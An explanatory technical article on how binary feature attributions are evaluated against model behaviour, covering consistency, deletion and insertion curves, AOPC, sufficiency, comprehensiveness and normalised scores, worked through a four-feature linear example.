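# Metrics for binary feature attributions and their agreement with model behaviour

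## What is a binary feature attribution, and how can it be checked against the model?

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing credit for it among the input's features, such as the patches of an image, the words of a text, or the columns of a table. A binary feature attribution, the coarsest kind, marks each feature as either in the explanation or not. The result is a mask, a vector α of zeros and ones with a 1 for each feature in the explanation.

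Researchers who work on text call such selections rationales, meaning the snippets of a document that support the model's output. Consumer law has something similar: a US lender that turns down a loan application must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". The notice is in effect a mask over the columns of the application, since it lists which columns counted but not how much. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines one bank's proposal for picking those reasons by algorithm.

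A notice alone doesn't show whether the reasons it lists are the right ones. To check them, one has to change the input according to the mask, run the model again, and compare the two outputs. Most metrics for masks are variations on this procedure.

### From scores to a mask

The model here is a classifier, a function f that takes an input x with n features and returns a probability for each of several classes. The probabilities sum to 1, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. The person explaining the model partly decides what counts as a feature. A standard image model takes in 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). Explaining a prediction in terms of individual numbers would be too detailed to be useful, so *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) groups them into 64 patches and treats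 each patch as one feature.

Most attribution methods give each feature a real-valued score for its importance to the prediction, rather than producing a mask directly. Three kinds of score are common. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), deletes random parts of the input, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the variants closest to the original. The coefficients are the scores. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which is the change in the output when a feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Gradient methods take the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which gives the saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional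 Networks* (2013).

Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. At most one of two conflicting rankings can be right for a given question about the model, which is a good reason to check them against it.

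The usual way to turn scores into a mask is to keep the k highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero, as Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. Papers choose k in different ways. Xue, Alur and Wong keep the top 25% of features. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the supporting evidence, sets k to the average length of the human markings in each dataset. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses a similar rule, which gives 3 words for a dataset of film-review sentences, 9 for one of hate speech and 15 for one of grammatical judgements. It also discards negative scores and breaks ties in favour of the earlier word.

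Some methods find a mask without first scoring the features. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes searching for a mask, with values anywhere between 0 and 1, that keeps the class probability close to 1. The checks below apply to any mask, however it was produced.

### A four-feature example

Consider a model with four features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and a score

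z = 3α₁ + 2α₂ − 4α₃ + 2α₄ − 0.5.

The model predicts the positive class when z is above zero, and the probability of that class is the logistic function of z, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The input to explain has all four features, so z = 3 + 2 − 4 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the model predicts the positive class with probability 0.924. Feature 3 counts against this prediction, since z would be 6.5 without it.

For a model this simple, the scores are fairly obvious. Xue's lecture slides, *CIS 7000 Lecture 20 Part 2*, propose using each feature's coefficient or its absolute value. SHAP, applied to z with absence counted as zero, also returns the coefficients 3, 2, −4 and 2.

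Let k be 2. If we rank by signed score, feature 1 comes first and features 2 and 4 tie for second. We break the tie in favour of the earlier position, which gives the mask (1, 1, 0, 0). If we rank by absolute value, feature 3 comes first and feature 1 second, which gives the mask (1, 0, 1, 0). The masks share only one feature, even though the model, the coefficients and k are the same. The second mask also doesn't show that the scores of its two features have opposite signs.

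Converting attribution scores to a binary mask loses their sign. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. From a mask with all three, a doctor could see that they mattered but not in which direction. If the mask had only sneezing and headache, she could not see that there was any evidence against the diagnosis.

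The mask also loses the sizes of the scores and their order. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that a top-k selection does not distinguish among the features it includes. They add that a small k risks leaving out features that matter, while a large k includes features that obscure the model's reasoning.

A binary mask can stay the same while the scores beneath it change substantially. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers cut numerical columns into ranges before training. Held-out accuracy stayed the same, and so did the top three features, but the SHAP scores moved by up to 59 times the method's sampling noise. The stable top three are reassuring for someone who only wants a shortlist, but much less so for someone who has to tell an applicant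 whether her age counted for a lot or a little.

### Masked inputs and consistency

To test a mask we need an input from which the unmarked features are gone. Most models cannot take an input with holes in it, so something has to fill the gaps. The simplest filler is zero. Multiply the input by the mask, coordinate by coordinate, and the result is the masked input, written x⊙α. More generally, one can choose any replacement value r and form

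α⊙x + (1 − α)⊙r,

which keeps x where the mask is 1 and puts r where it is 0. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices: all zeros, the average over the population, a sample from the training data, or a structured substitute such as a blurred copy of the image. LIME greys out the missing patches. In the four-feature example the input is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the replacement value is zero, so the masked input is simply α.

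The choice of replacement affects the scores before any test begins. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient multiplied by the feature's value minus its average. Suppose feature 1 is present in 90% of the data and each of the others in half. The scores are then 0.3, 1, −2 and 1. Feature 1 drops from first place to third, and the top-2 mask becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), although the model has not changed. Masking can also produce an input, such as a photograph with most of its patches blacked out, that is unlike anything in ordinary training data.

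With a masked input in hand, we can compare predictions. Two inputs are in prediction agreement when the model assigns them the same top class, whatever the confidence. Xue, Alur and Wong write this as f(x) ≅ f(x′), and call an explanation consistent at x when

f(x) ≅ f(x⊙α),

that is, when the masked input receives the same class as the full one. In one of their illustrations, an image classifier labels a photograph "Goldfish". They keep the quarter of the image with the highest SHAP scores and black out the rest. The label is still "Goldfish", so the mask is consistent.

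(Lundberg and Lee use the word "consistency" for something else: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, the feature's score should not fall. That is a property of a scoring method across models. Consistency in the present sense concerns one mask and one prediction.)

In the four-feature model, the mask (1, 1, 0, 0) is consistent, with z = 4.5 and a probability of 0.989. The model is more confident than it was on the full input because the mask removes feature 3. The mask (1, 0, 1, 0) gives z = −1.5 and a probability of 0.182, so the class flips to negative and the mask fails. It fails even though features 1 and 3 have the largest effects on z, because feature 3 counts against the prediction. A failure of consistency therefore does not show that the mask selected unimportant features.

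Consistency is an easy test to pass. The mask of all ones is consistent for every model and every input because it changes nothing, so the test is informative only for masks that leave out a good deal of the input. Even then, the result is only pass or fail and doesn't reflect the size of the predicted probability. A masked input with a probability of 0.51 for the positive class passes, just as one with a probability of 0.989 does.

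### Faithfulness without an answer key

We check an explanation against the model because asking an expert whether it makes sense measures only how convincing it is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this property plausibility and separates it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Researchers had often conflated the two. The paper gives the worrying example of a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false explanation.

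An attribution can also look wrong to a person but describe the model correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new pictures, it predicted "Wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. When it mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. Snow doesn't distinguish a wolf from a husky, but the explanation correctly showed what the classifier had used. It was also useful, since 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the model before they saw the explanations and 3 did afterwards.

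An odd-looking explanation may come from a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and visual inspection cannot show which, as Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) stress in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable.

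Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should have no part in evaluating faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to grade its explanations, they would not need the explanations. Comparing explanations with human-marked evidence does not help either, since that evidence shows what ought to matter rather than what the model used. An improvement in users' performance is also weak evidence of faithfulness. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though every explanation would be false.

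Ideally, one would check an attribution against a list of the features the model relied on, but usually no such list exists. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, gives this as the main reason evaluation is hard. Zhou and colleagues add that the problem is inherent in the purpose of attribution. A hospital might use attributions to find out whether a cancer classifier relies on a timestamp in the corner of its X-rays, but if the hospital already knew about every such artefact, it could test for them directly.

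The features a model uses are known only in somewhat artificial settings, not for the classifiers that banks or hospitals run. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that were simple enough to read and used at most ten features for any input, and LIME recovered over 90% of those features on average. Zhou and colleagues scrambled the labels of a natural dataset and added a watermark that predicted the new labels, so any accurate model had to use the watermark. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses fully synthetic settings.

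Anyone with access to the model can run it on any number of altered inputs, and its responses provide indirect evidence for checking an attribution. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all such tests as proxies for a process that nobody observes directly, each with its own assumptions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead defines faithfulness in terms of the interventions themselves. An attribution is faithful under this definition if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for those interventions. The training requirement is demanding, and an ordinary image classifier tested with blacked-out patches would not meet it.

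Shanklin and colleagues hold that "faithfulness" names a real relation between an explanation and a model's behaviour, but doesn't specify which altered inputs to compare, what response to count in the explanation's favour, or how to combine the results. This seems right. On this view, consistency is the form of faithfulness we get by making one comparison and looking only at the top class.

Two comparisons check a mask better than one. DeYoung and colleagues keep only the marked features to test whether they are enough for the model to reach its prediction. They then remove those features and keep everything else to test whether the mask includes the features the prediction needs. In *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) impose both conditions on masks over the tiles of a pathology slide. The class probability must stay above one threshold with only the marked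 tiles and fall below another without them. They add that tiles sufficient for the model's output may not be enough for a pathologist to make the diagnosis.

In the four-feature model, the mask (1, 1, 0, 0) does well on both counts. Features 1 and 2 alone give a probability of 0.989, and removing them lowers z to −2.5 and the probability to 0.076. A mask can also do well on only one count. Feature 2 alone is enough for a positive prediction, with z = 1.5 and a probability of 0.818, but it isn't necessary, because the other three features without it still give z = 0.5 and a probability of 0.622.

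## What do deletion and insertion tests measure?

Deletion and insertion tests use a series of masked inputs and record the class probability for each, whereas consistency needs only one masked input and its top class. They also need a ranking of all the features by claimed importance, rather than just a mask.

1. Run the model on the full input and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Swap the top-ranked feature for the replacement value, run the model again, and record the new probability of that same class.
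3. Carry on down the ranking until no features remain. With images, one usually removes many pixels at each step.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of features removed, and take the area under the curve.

If the top-ranked features support the prediction, the probability drops early and the area is small. The insertion test starts with every feature set to its replacement value and restores the original values in the same order. The probability should then rise early, so a large area is good.

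The four-feature model has z = 3α₁ + 2α₂ − 4α₃ + 2α₄ − 0.5, so ranking its features by coefficient gives the order 1, 2, 4, 3.

| Step | Features left in deletion | Probability | Features present in insertion | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.924 | none | 0.378 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.378 | 1 | 0.924 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 0.076 | 1, 2 | 0.989 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.011 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.998 |
| 4 | none | 0.378 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.924 |

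To get the area, join the five points with straight lines. Each step covers a quarter of the axis, and the two end points count half, so the deletion area is

(0.924/2 + 0.378 + 0.076 + 0.011 + 0.378/2) / 4 = 0.279.

The same sum for insertion gives 0.891.

The deletion curve rises at its last step, from 0.011 to 0.378, which is the probability this model gives the positive class when no features are present. Only feature 3 remains before that step, and it counts against the positive class, so removing it raises z from −4.5 to −0.5. A deletion curve therefore need not fall at every step or end at zero. The curves for all rankings have the same two end points, so only the points in between can distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

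### From pixel flipping to RISE

The earliest version of the test, pixel flipping, worked on images whose pixels were either on or off. Researchers flipped the pixels one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and watched the classifier's score. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to colour photographs and to regions of any size. They call the order "most relevant first" and summarise the result as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

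AOPC = (1/(L+1)) · Σₖ [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L,

averaged over all the images. Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals and f is the score of the predicted class. AOPC is the average fall in the score, so a high value is good. It carries essentially the same information as the area under the curve, turned upside down.

Samek and colleagues filled 9 × 9 pixel squares with random colours and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about whether the top of the ranking was right. They compared three ways of making heatmaps on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network so that the pixels' shares add up to that score, had the largest AOPC on all three datasets.

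Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the current names in *RISE*, a paper on an attribution method of the same name. The method scores each pixel by the average class probability over random masks that leave the pixel visible. To evaluate it, they defined deletion and insertion as the two areas above and ran both tests on ImageNet photographs. With the ResNet50 classifier, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME.

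### Why insertion is deletion in reverse

We can also delete the least relevant features first. A good ranking should then keep the probability high for as long as possible, so a large area is good. This test is equivalent to insertion because it uses the same inputs in reverse order. Removing the n − k least important features leaves the k most important ones, which are the features present after k steps of insertion. In the example, deleting in the order 3, 4, 2, 1 gives probabilities of 0.924, 0.998, 0.989, 0.924 and 0.378. These are the values in the insertion column from bottom to top, so the area is again 0.891.

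*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau et al., 2022) uses this equivalence to define insertion. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty et al., 2026), a paper on attribution for video models, omits least-relevant-first deletion because it would repeat the insertion results.

The equivalence holds only if both tests use the same replacement value and cover the whole range. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant colour but insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image. Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels in their deletion tests, to keep the images reasonably close to real ones. Deleting the least relevant 15% tests the model only on images with at least 85% of their pixels intact, whereas the first steps of insertion test it on an almost empty image.

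*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion on similar grounds. Deletion starts from the real image and stays near it for a while, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank. This is a good argument for a deletion test that stops early, but a weaker one for a full curve, which also ends at the blank image. The paper also points out that deletion favours maps that sharply pick out a small region, because the score falls fast, while insertion favours more spread-out maps, because they bring in useful secondary evidence sooner.

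### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

A single mask has no ranking inside it, so it doesn't determine either curve. The two comparisons that DeYoung and colleagues make need only a mask, and each gives a score. Write S for the set of marked features and f for the probability of the class the model predicted on the full input. Then

sufficiency = f(x) − f(S only),

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without S).

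Sufficiency is how much the probability falls when only the marked features are kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is how much it falls when the marked features are removed, so higher is better. (The name "sufficiency" is a little confusing, since a highly sufficient mask has a low score.) Here are the scores of four masks in the running example, where f(x) = 0.924.

| Marked features | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
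|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 − 0.924 = 0 | 0.924 − 0.378 = 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.924 − 0.818 = 0.106 | 0.924 − 0.622 = 0.302 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.924 − 0.989 = −0.065 | 0.924 − 0.076 = 0.848 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.924 − 0.182 = 0.742 | 0.924 − 0.971 = −0.047 |

Feature 1 does better than feature 2 on both scores, as its larger coefficient would suggest. Its sufficiency is exactly zero even though features 2, 3 and 4 all affect the model. When all three are present, their contributions to z happen to cancel (2 − 4 + 2 = 0), so removing them together changes nothing.

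Both scores can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after losing the features that supposedly explain its prediction, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive. This happens in the last row because the mask includes feature 3, which lowers the probability. Sufficiency is negative for the mask of features 1 and 2 because it leaves out feature 3, so the probability is higher than with the full input. Since lower sufficiency counts as better, this mask scores better than one that reproduces the original probability exactly. That ranking is debatable, because it suits someone who wants the evidence for the prediction but not someone who wants to reproduce the model's actual confidence.

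Mask size affects both scores. A mask of all ones has a sufficiency of zero for any model, so comparisons are fair only between masks of equal size. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) points out that ERASER's rule takes the mask size from human markings, which leaves no good choice of size when there are no markings. The rule also makes scores from different datasets incomparable, since each dataset has its own mask size.

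DeYoung and colleagues deal with this by also averaging scores over five masks, which contain the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. This average evaluates a nested family of masks rather than a single mask, and building such a family requires a ranking of the words.

If we average over every possible size instead of five, we can compute both metrics from the deletion and insertion curves. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) write comprehensiveness as the average fall in f as features are removed, most important first, and note that this is the AOPC image researchers already used. Sufficiency is likewise the average gap between f(x) and the insertion curve. Text and image researchers have therefore been running much the same two tests under different names.

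Conventions for scoring these tests vary, and the choice changes the result. In the example, the area under the deletion curve is 0.279. The average fall is 0.571 over all five points, or 0.714 without the starting point, where the fall is zero by definition. All three numbers describe the same ranking on the same model, so scores from different papers can't be compared without checking how each was calculated.

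### How many deletions change the class?

Decision-flip measures, like consistency, depend only on whether the top class changes, not on the size of the probability. Zhou and Shah describe two that were already in use. The first, the flip rate, is the fraction of inputs in a dataset whose class changes when the single top-ranked feature is removed, and higher is better. The second is the fraction of features that must be removed, in ranked order, before the class changes. Lower is better, and the score is 1 if the class never changes.

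In the example, removing feature 1 lowers the probability to 0.378, so the class changes at the first step under the ranking 1, 2, 4, 3, and the fraction is 1/4. Ranking by the absolute size of the coefficient instead gives 3, 1, 2, 4. Removing the features in that order gives probabilities of 0.998, 0.971, 0.818 and 0.378, so the class doesn't change until the input is empty, and the fraction is 1.

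The fraction depends on the ranking and isn't always the smallest that would change the class. With the ranking 2, 1, 4, 3, the class changes after two removals, although removing feature 1 alone would have changed it. Finding the smallest deletion requires searching over sets of features, which takes much more computation.

Redundant evidence is a particular problem for the test that removes one feature. Zhou and Shah give the example of a film review with three words of praise that mean about the same thing. Removing any one of them leaves two, so the class doesn't change, however good the ranking is. Removing several features, as comprehensiveness does, avoids this problem. A simple flip test for a single mask removes all the marked features and checks whether the class changes. In the example with features 1 and 2, the class changes for the mask of feature 1 but not for the mask of feature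 2.

### Which scores apply to a single mask?

Consistency, sufficiency, comprehensiveness and this last flip test all take one mask and one input. The deletion and insertion areas, the averages over several sizes and the fraction needed for a flip all require a full ranking. They use only this ranking from the attribution, so multiplying all its scores by ten doesn't change the results.

To run a deletion test on a mask alone, we rank the marked features above the unmarked ones and break ties within each group. How we break the ties can change the result a lot. In the example, the mask of features 1 and 2 fits four rankings, whose deletion areas range from 0.279 (for the ranking 1, 2, 4, 3) to 0.542 (for 2, 1, 3, 4).

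Other metrics check the scores themselves, and these say little about a mask. The best known is infidelity. As Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, define it, one alters the input at random, uses the attribution scores a to predict how much the output will change, and squares the error:

infidelity = average of [(x − x′)·a − (f(x) − f(x′))]²,

where x′ is the altered input. Lower is better. A mask does badly here because it makes no claim about sizes. If we put a mask in as though it were a list of scores, a 1 becomes a prediction that removing the feature will lower the probability by 1, from certainty to nothing.

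Infidelity can rate an empty mask better than one that marks the right features. In the example, suppose each alteration removes one of the four features, chosen at random. The actual falls in probability are 0.546, 0.302, −0.074 and 0.302. The mask of features 1 and 2, the right ones, did very well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but its infidelity is 0.197, which is worse than the empty mask's 0.122.

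Infidelity also takes many model evaluations, because it averages over random alterations and the average converges slowly. Iselborn and colleagues used 640 evaluations for it, compared with 40 for a deterministic step-by-step removal test.

Zhou and Shah describe a version that removes each feature by itself and correlates the ranking of the resulting falls with the ranking of the attribution scores. Rank correlation ignores the sizes of the falls and scores, but a mask may still be unable to reach a perfect correlation. In the example, the coefficients get a correlation of 1. The mask of features 1 and 2 gets 0.71, and no mask gets above 0.82, because a mask's two values cannot reproduce an order with three distinct levels.

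Sensitivity-n, a related metric, compares the sum of the attribution scores over a set of n features with the fall in output when all n are removed together. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt et al., 2024) shows that for a very simple model, no scores can satisfy this metric for every n. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two features is present and 0 otherwise, and both are present. Removing one feature changes nothing, so each score should be 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the scores should add up to 1. A mask that marks both features avoids this conflict because it doesn't divide the credit between them.

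### Comparing with a random order

A deletion area of 0.279 means little without a baseline, such as the average for a random ranking. Averaged over all 24 possible orders of the four features, the deletion and insertion areas are both 0.624. The ranking 1, 2, 4, 3 is clearly better than random on both tests, with a deletion area of 0.279 and an insertion area of 0.891. The ranking by absolute size is clearly worse than random on both, with a deletion area of 0.859 and an insertion area of 0.367, even though it orders the four effects correctly by strength. It does badly because both tests are based on the assumption that the top-ranked features support the prediction, and feature 3 is strong evidence against it.

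*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) tested attributions for one neural network that forecasts 174,685 separate series of grocery sales, each for one product in one shop. A forecast has no class probability, so the study tracked how far the forecast moved as it masked parts of the past data. Random rankings served as the control. A good ranking should move the forecast sooner than a random one in the deletion test, and bring it back to its original value sooner in the insertion test. For each of 30 randomly chosen series, the study measured the gap between the curve for the attribution's order and the curve for a random order.

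The average gap was 0.217 for deletion (p = 0.00003) and 0.271 for insertion (p = 0.003). The scores also depend on a random sample of background data, so the study repeated the experiment with five different samples. The average gaps stayed within 0.216–0.263 for deletion and 0.269–0.284 for insertion. This is good evidence that, on average, the rankings contain information about the model.

The result is much weaker evidence about any particular forecast than about the population of series. The gaps had a standard deviation of 0.24 across series for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If they were roughly normally distributed, around a quarter of all series would have a negative insertion gap, meaning that a random order did better. Kechyn acknowledges this spread and claims faithfulness only for the population. It is also not entirely clear what the test evaluated. The paper mainly proposes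 a way to credit whole groups of inputs, such as recent trend or promotions, but the role of the background sample suggests that the rankings came from SHAP scores for individual positions.

Some well-known methods have done worse than a random removal order. Samek and colleagues included this control in 2015, and heatmaps made from gradients did worse than random on one dataset of scenes. With the same classifier and a different dataset, they did better than random, at least over the first removals. The classifier had been trained on photographs like those in the second dataset, and the paper attributes the failure to gradients being unreliable for images unlike the training data.

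DeYoung and colleagues gave words random scores and averaged the results over ten runs. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against source texts, the random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.034 and a sufficiency of 0.122. People often read a language model's attention weights, which it uses to combine information from different words, as an explanation. These weights scored 0.037 and 0.122, hardly better than random. LIME scored 0.212 and 0.014 on the same model.

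Beating a random order is a weak test, however, especially for images. Trędowicz and colleagues subtract the deletion area from the insertion area and add a second control, which ranks the centre of the picture highest and does not use the model. On one of their three video datasets, this difference, the spatial gap, was −0.031 for a random ranking, 0.101 for the centre control and 0.205 for integrated gradients, a standard attribution method. The centre control therefore scored about half as high as integrated gradients. People tend to point cameras at what matters, so an attribution method can score better by favouring the centre, even if its ranking reflects nothing about the classifier.

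(The random gap is slightly negative there, though in the four-feature example it is exactly zero. The likely reason is that the video tests stop after 14 of 16 steps. Deletion then includes an input that is nearly complete, and insertion has no counterpart to it.)

An attribution method can also fail to beat a random ranking without being wrong. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients, which correctly describes how the output changes when a feature increases. Yet Iselborn and colleagues found that on linear models the gradient did about as well as a random ranking in a step-by-step removal test. Removing a feature moves it to a replacement value, which can be higher or lower than its actual value. If a feature has a positive coefficient and a below-average value, replacing it with the average raises the output. The removal test measures the effect of having the actual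 value instead of the replacement, whereas the gradient describes the effect of a small increase. Methods such as SHAP do well on removal tests partly because they also compare the input with a baseline.

### Comparing scores across models

The RISE results also cover a second classifier, VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues remark that the values are better for ResNet50, which makes sense because it classifies better. This is true of insertion for all four attribution methods they tested, but on deletion all four did better with VGG16. RISE, for instance, scored 0.098 on VGG16 and 0.108 on ResNet50. If both tests measured only explanation quality, it would be strange for every method to do better with VGG16 on one test and worse on the other. A simpler account is that VGG16 loses confidence faster on damaged images of any kind, which would lower the area under both curves however the pixels were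 ranked.

Edin and colleagues show that this problem is general. They take two linear models with four binary features, all present, and rank the features perfectly in both cases:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄,

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄.

Both models output 1. Averaged over the four removals, comprehensiveness is 0.75 for f₁ and 0.90 for f₂, and sufficiency is 0.50 and 0.35, respectively. The explanations are equally correct, but f₂'s scores better on both metrics because f₂ relies mostly on one feature, so its output falls sooner.

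Interactions between features can have an even larger effect. Suppose a model adds 0.7 if feature 1 *or* feature 2 is present, and 0.3 if feature 3 *or* feature 4 is. Its average fall is between 0.325 and 0.6, depending on the ranking. If each "or" becomes "and", the range is 0.65 to 0.925, so even the worst ranking for the second model scores higher on comprehensiveness than the best ranking for the first.

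Real models differ in the same way. On short restaurant reviews, the largest average fall any ranking could achieve was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the first model and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared such scores across models, often to argue that a new training method makes a model easier to explain. The raw scores aren't enough to establish this, though the conclusions may still be right.

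The fix they propose, normalised AOPC, is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ranking could get on the same model and input, and to report where the actual score falls between them:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

In the running example, the average fall over the four removals can range from 0.102 to 0.714. The ranking 1, 2, 4, 3 has the highest possible average fall, so its normalised comprehensiveness is 1. We could not tell from the raw score of 0.714 alone that it was the maximum. The ranking by absolute size has an average fall of 0.133 and a normalised score of 0.05.

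Finding the exact limits requires trying all n! rankings, which is impractical beyond about a dozen features. Edin and colleagues instead use beam search, which builds rankings one feature at a time, keeps only the B best partial rankings at each step, and needs about B·n² runs of the model. Keeping five partial rankings was enough on four of their five datasets, and a 512-token text then took around ten minutes. The fifth dataset, of news articles, needed a thousand, perhaps because some of its features matter only when several are removed together.

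Normalising changed how models ranked against each other, sometimes drastically. On the news articles, the correlation between the models' comprehensiveness rankings before and after normalising was only 0.25, where 1 means an identical order. Normalising had much less effect on how attribution methods ranked within one model, where the correlations were between 0.81 and 0.99. So someone only choosing between LIME and SHAP for a given model can usually skip normalising.

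Some differences between models remained after normalisation. On long reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another, although both were trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model combines features in ways that violate the assumptions of current attribution methods, but they haven't tested this. They also expect decision-flip measures to have the same weakness as raw AOPC, since a model that relies on few features will change its prediction after fewer deletions, however good the explanation is.

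## If the marked features give the same prediction, what has been shown?

A mask's consistency shows only that the marked features are enough for the model to predict the same class when the other features are set to replacement values. It doesn't show that the model relied on the marked features when it had the full input, or that two masks with the same prediction are equally good explanations.

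Even so, Jin and colleagues note that researchers commonly check, for both images and text, whether two masks α and α′ lead to the same prediction, f(x⊙α) ≅ f(x⊙α′). Consistency is the case where α′ is all ones.

Averaging consistency over N inputs gives a score for an attribution method. Paissan, Subakan and Ravanelli (2023), in *Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization*, introduced it as "fidelity-to-input", and later papers call it input fidelity:

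input fidelity = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[top class of f(xᵢ) = top class of f(xᵢ⊙αᵢ)],

where 1[·] is 1 if the classes match and 0 if they don't. Their reasoning was that the explanation of a handwritten digit should not itself look like a different digit to the classifier. *Robin* (2023), a paper on classifiers of program code, uses the same score under the name FS-M, and work on learned feature selection often calls it post-hoc accuracy. ("Accuracy" here means agreement with the model's own prediction, so a mask can score well on an input that the model gets wrong.)

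High scores can be hard to get. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, trained a network to draw masks over recordings of 50 kinds of environmental sound. Its masks preserved the predicted class for 42% of the recordings, compared with 33% for masks from Grad-CAM, a gradient method that produces coarse heatmaps, and 7% for masks from plain gradients.

### Many masks, few classes

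A model with K classes sorts the 2ⁿ masks of an input with n features into at most K groups by predicted class, and consistency only measures whether a mask is in the same group as the full input. An image with 64 patches has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ masks. If the model has 1,000 classes, at least one group must contain more than 10¹⁶ of them.

In the four-feature example, 10 of the 16 masks are consistent.

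| Features marked | Consistent | Not consistent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | { } |
| 1 | {1}, {2}, {4} | {3} |
| 2 | {1, 2}, {1, 4}, {2, 4} | {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} |
| 3 | {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4} | {2, 3, 4} |
| 4 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | |

The masks {1} and {2, 4} both pass the consistency test, although they have no feature in common, and the test gives no reason to prefer either. The mask {1, 2, 3} also passes, even though feature 3 is evidence against the prediction.

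A single feature picked at random passes three times out of four, so a pass is weak evidence here that an attribution method has found anything. A pass would be stronger evidence on a model where random masks of the same size nearly always fail.

### Copies, blanks and low confidence

A mask of all ones always passes, so a method can raise its input fidelity by marking more of the input. This matters for the first published scores. Paissan and colleagues trained a network to draw explanations of black-and-white images, using each training image as its own target, and computed the scores on clean images. A network that copied the digit would do very well on that test. Their network scored 98.0% on handwritten digits, against 23.9% for Grad-CAM. The difference shows that the classifier still recognises the drawn digits, but it is weak evidence of which parts of a digit mattered. The method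 is more informative on images of two overlapping digits, where it has to leave one out.

Ignoring confidence matters more when there are many classes, since a top class needs a probability only slightly above 1/K, which is 0.5 for two classes but 0.001 for a thousand. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a photograph that a classifier labels "wash basin" with a probability of 0.6. They find a small set of pixels that keeps the label, but with a probability of 0.04. It would be odd to say that these pixels explain the model's confidence in a wash basin. (Nor does a pass show that the class would survive if we added a few more pixels.)

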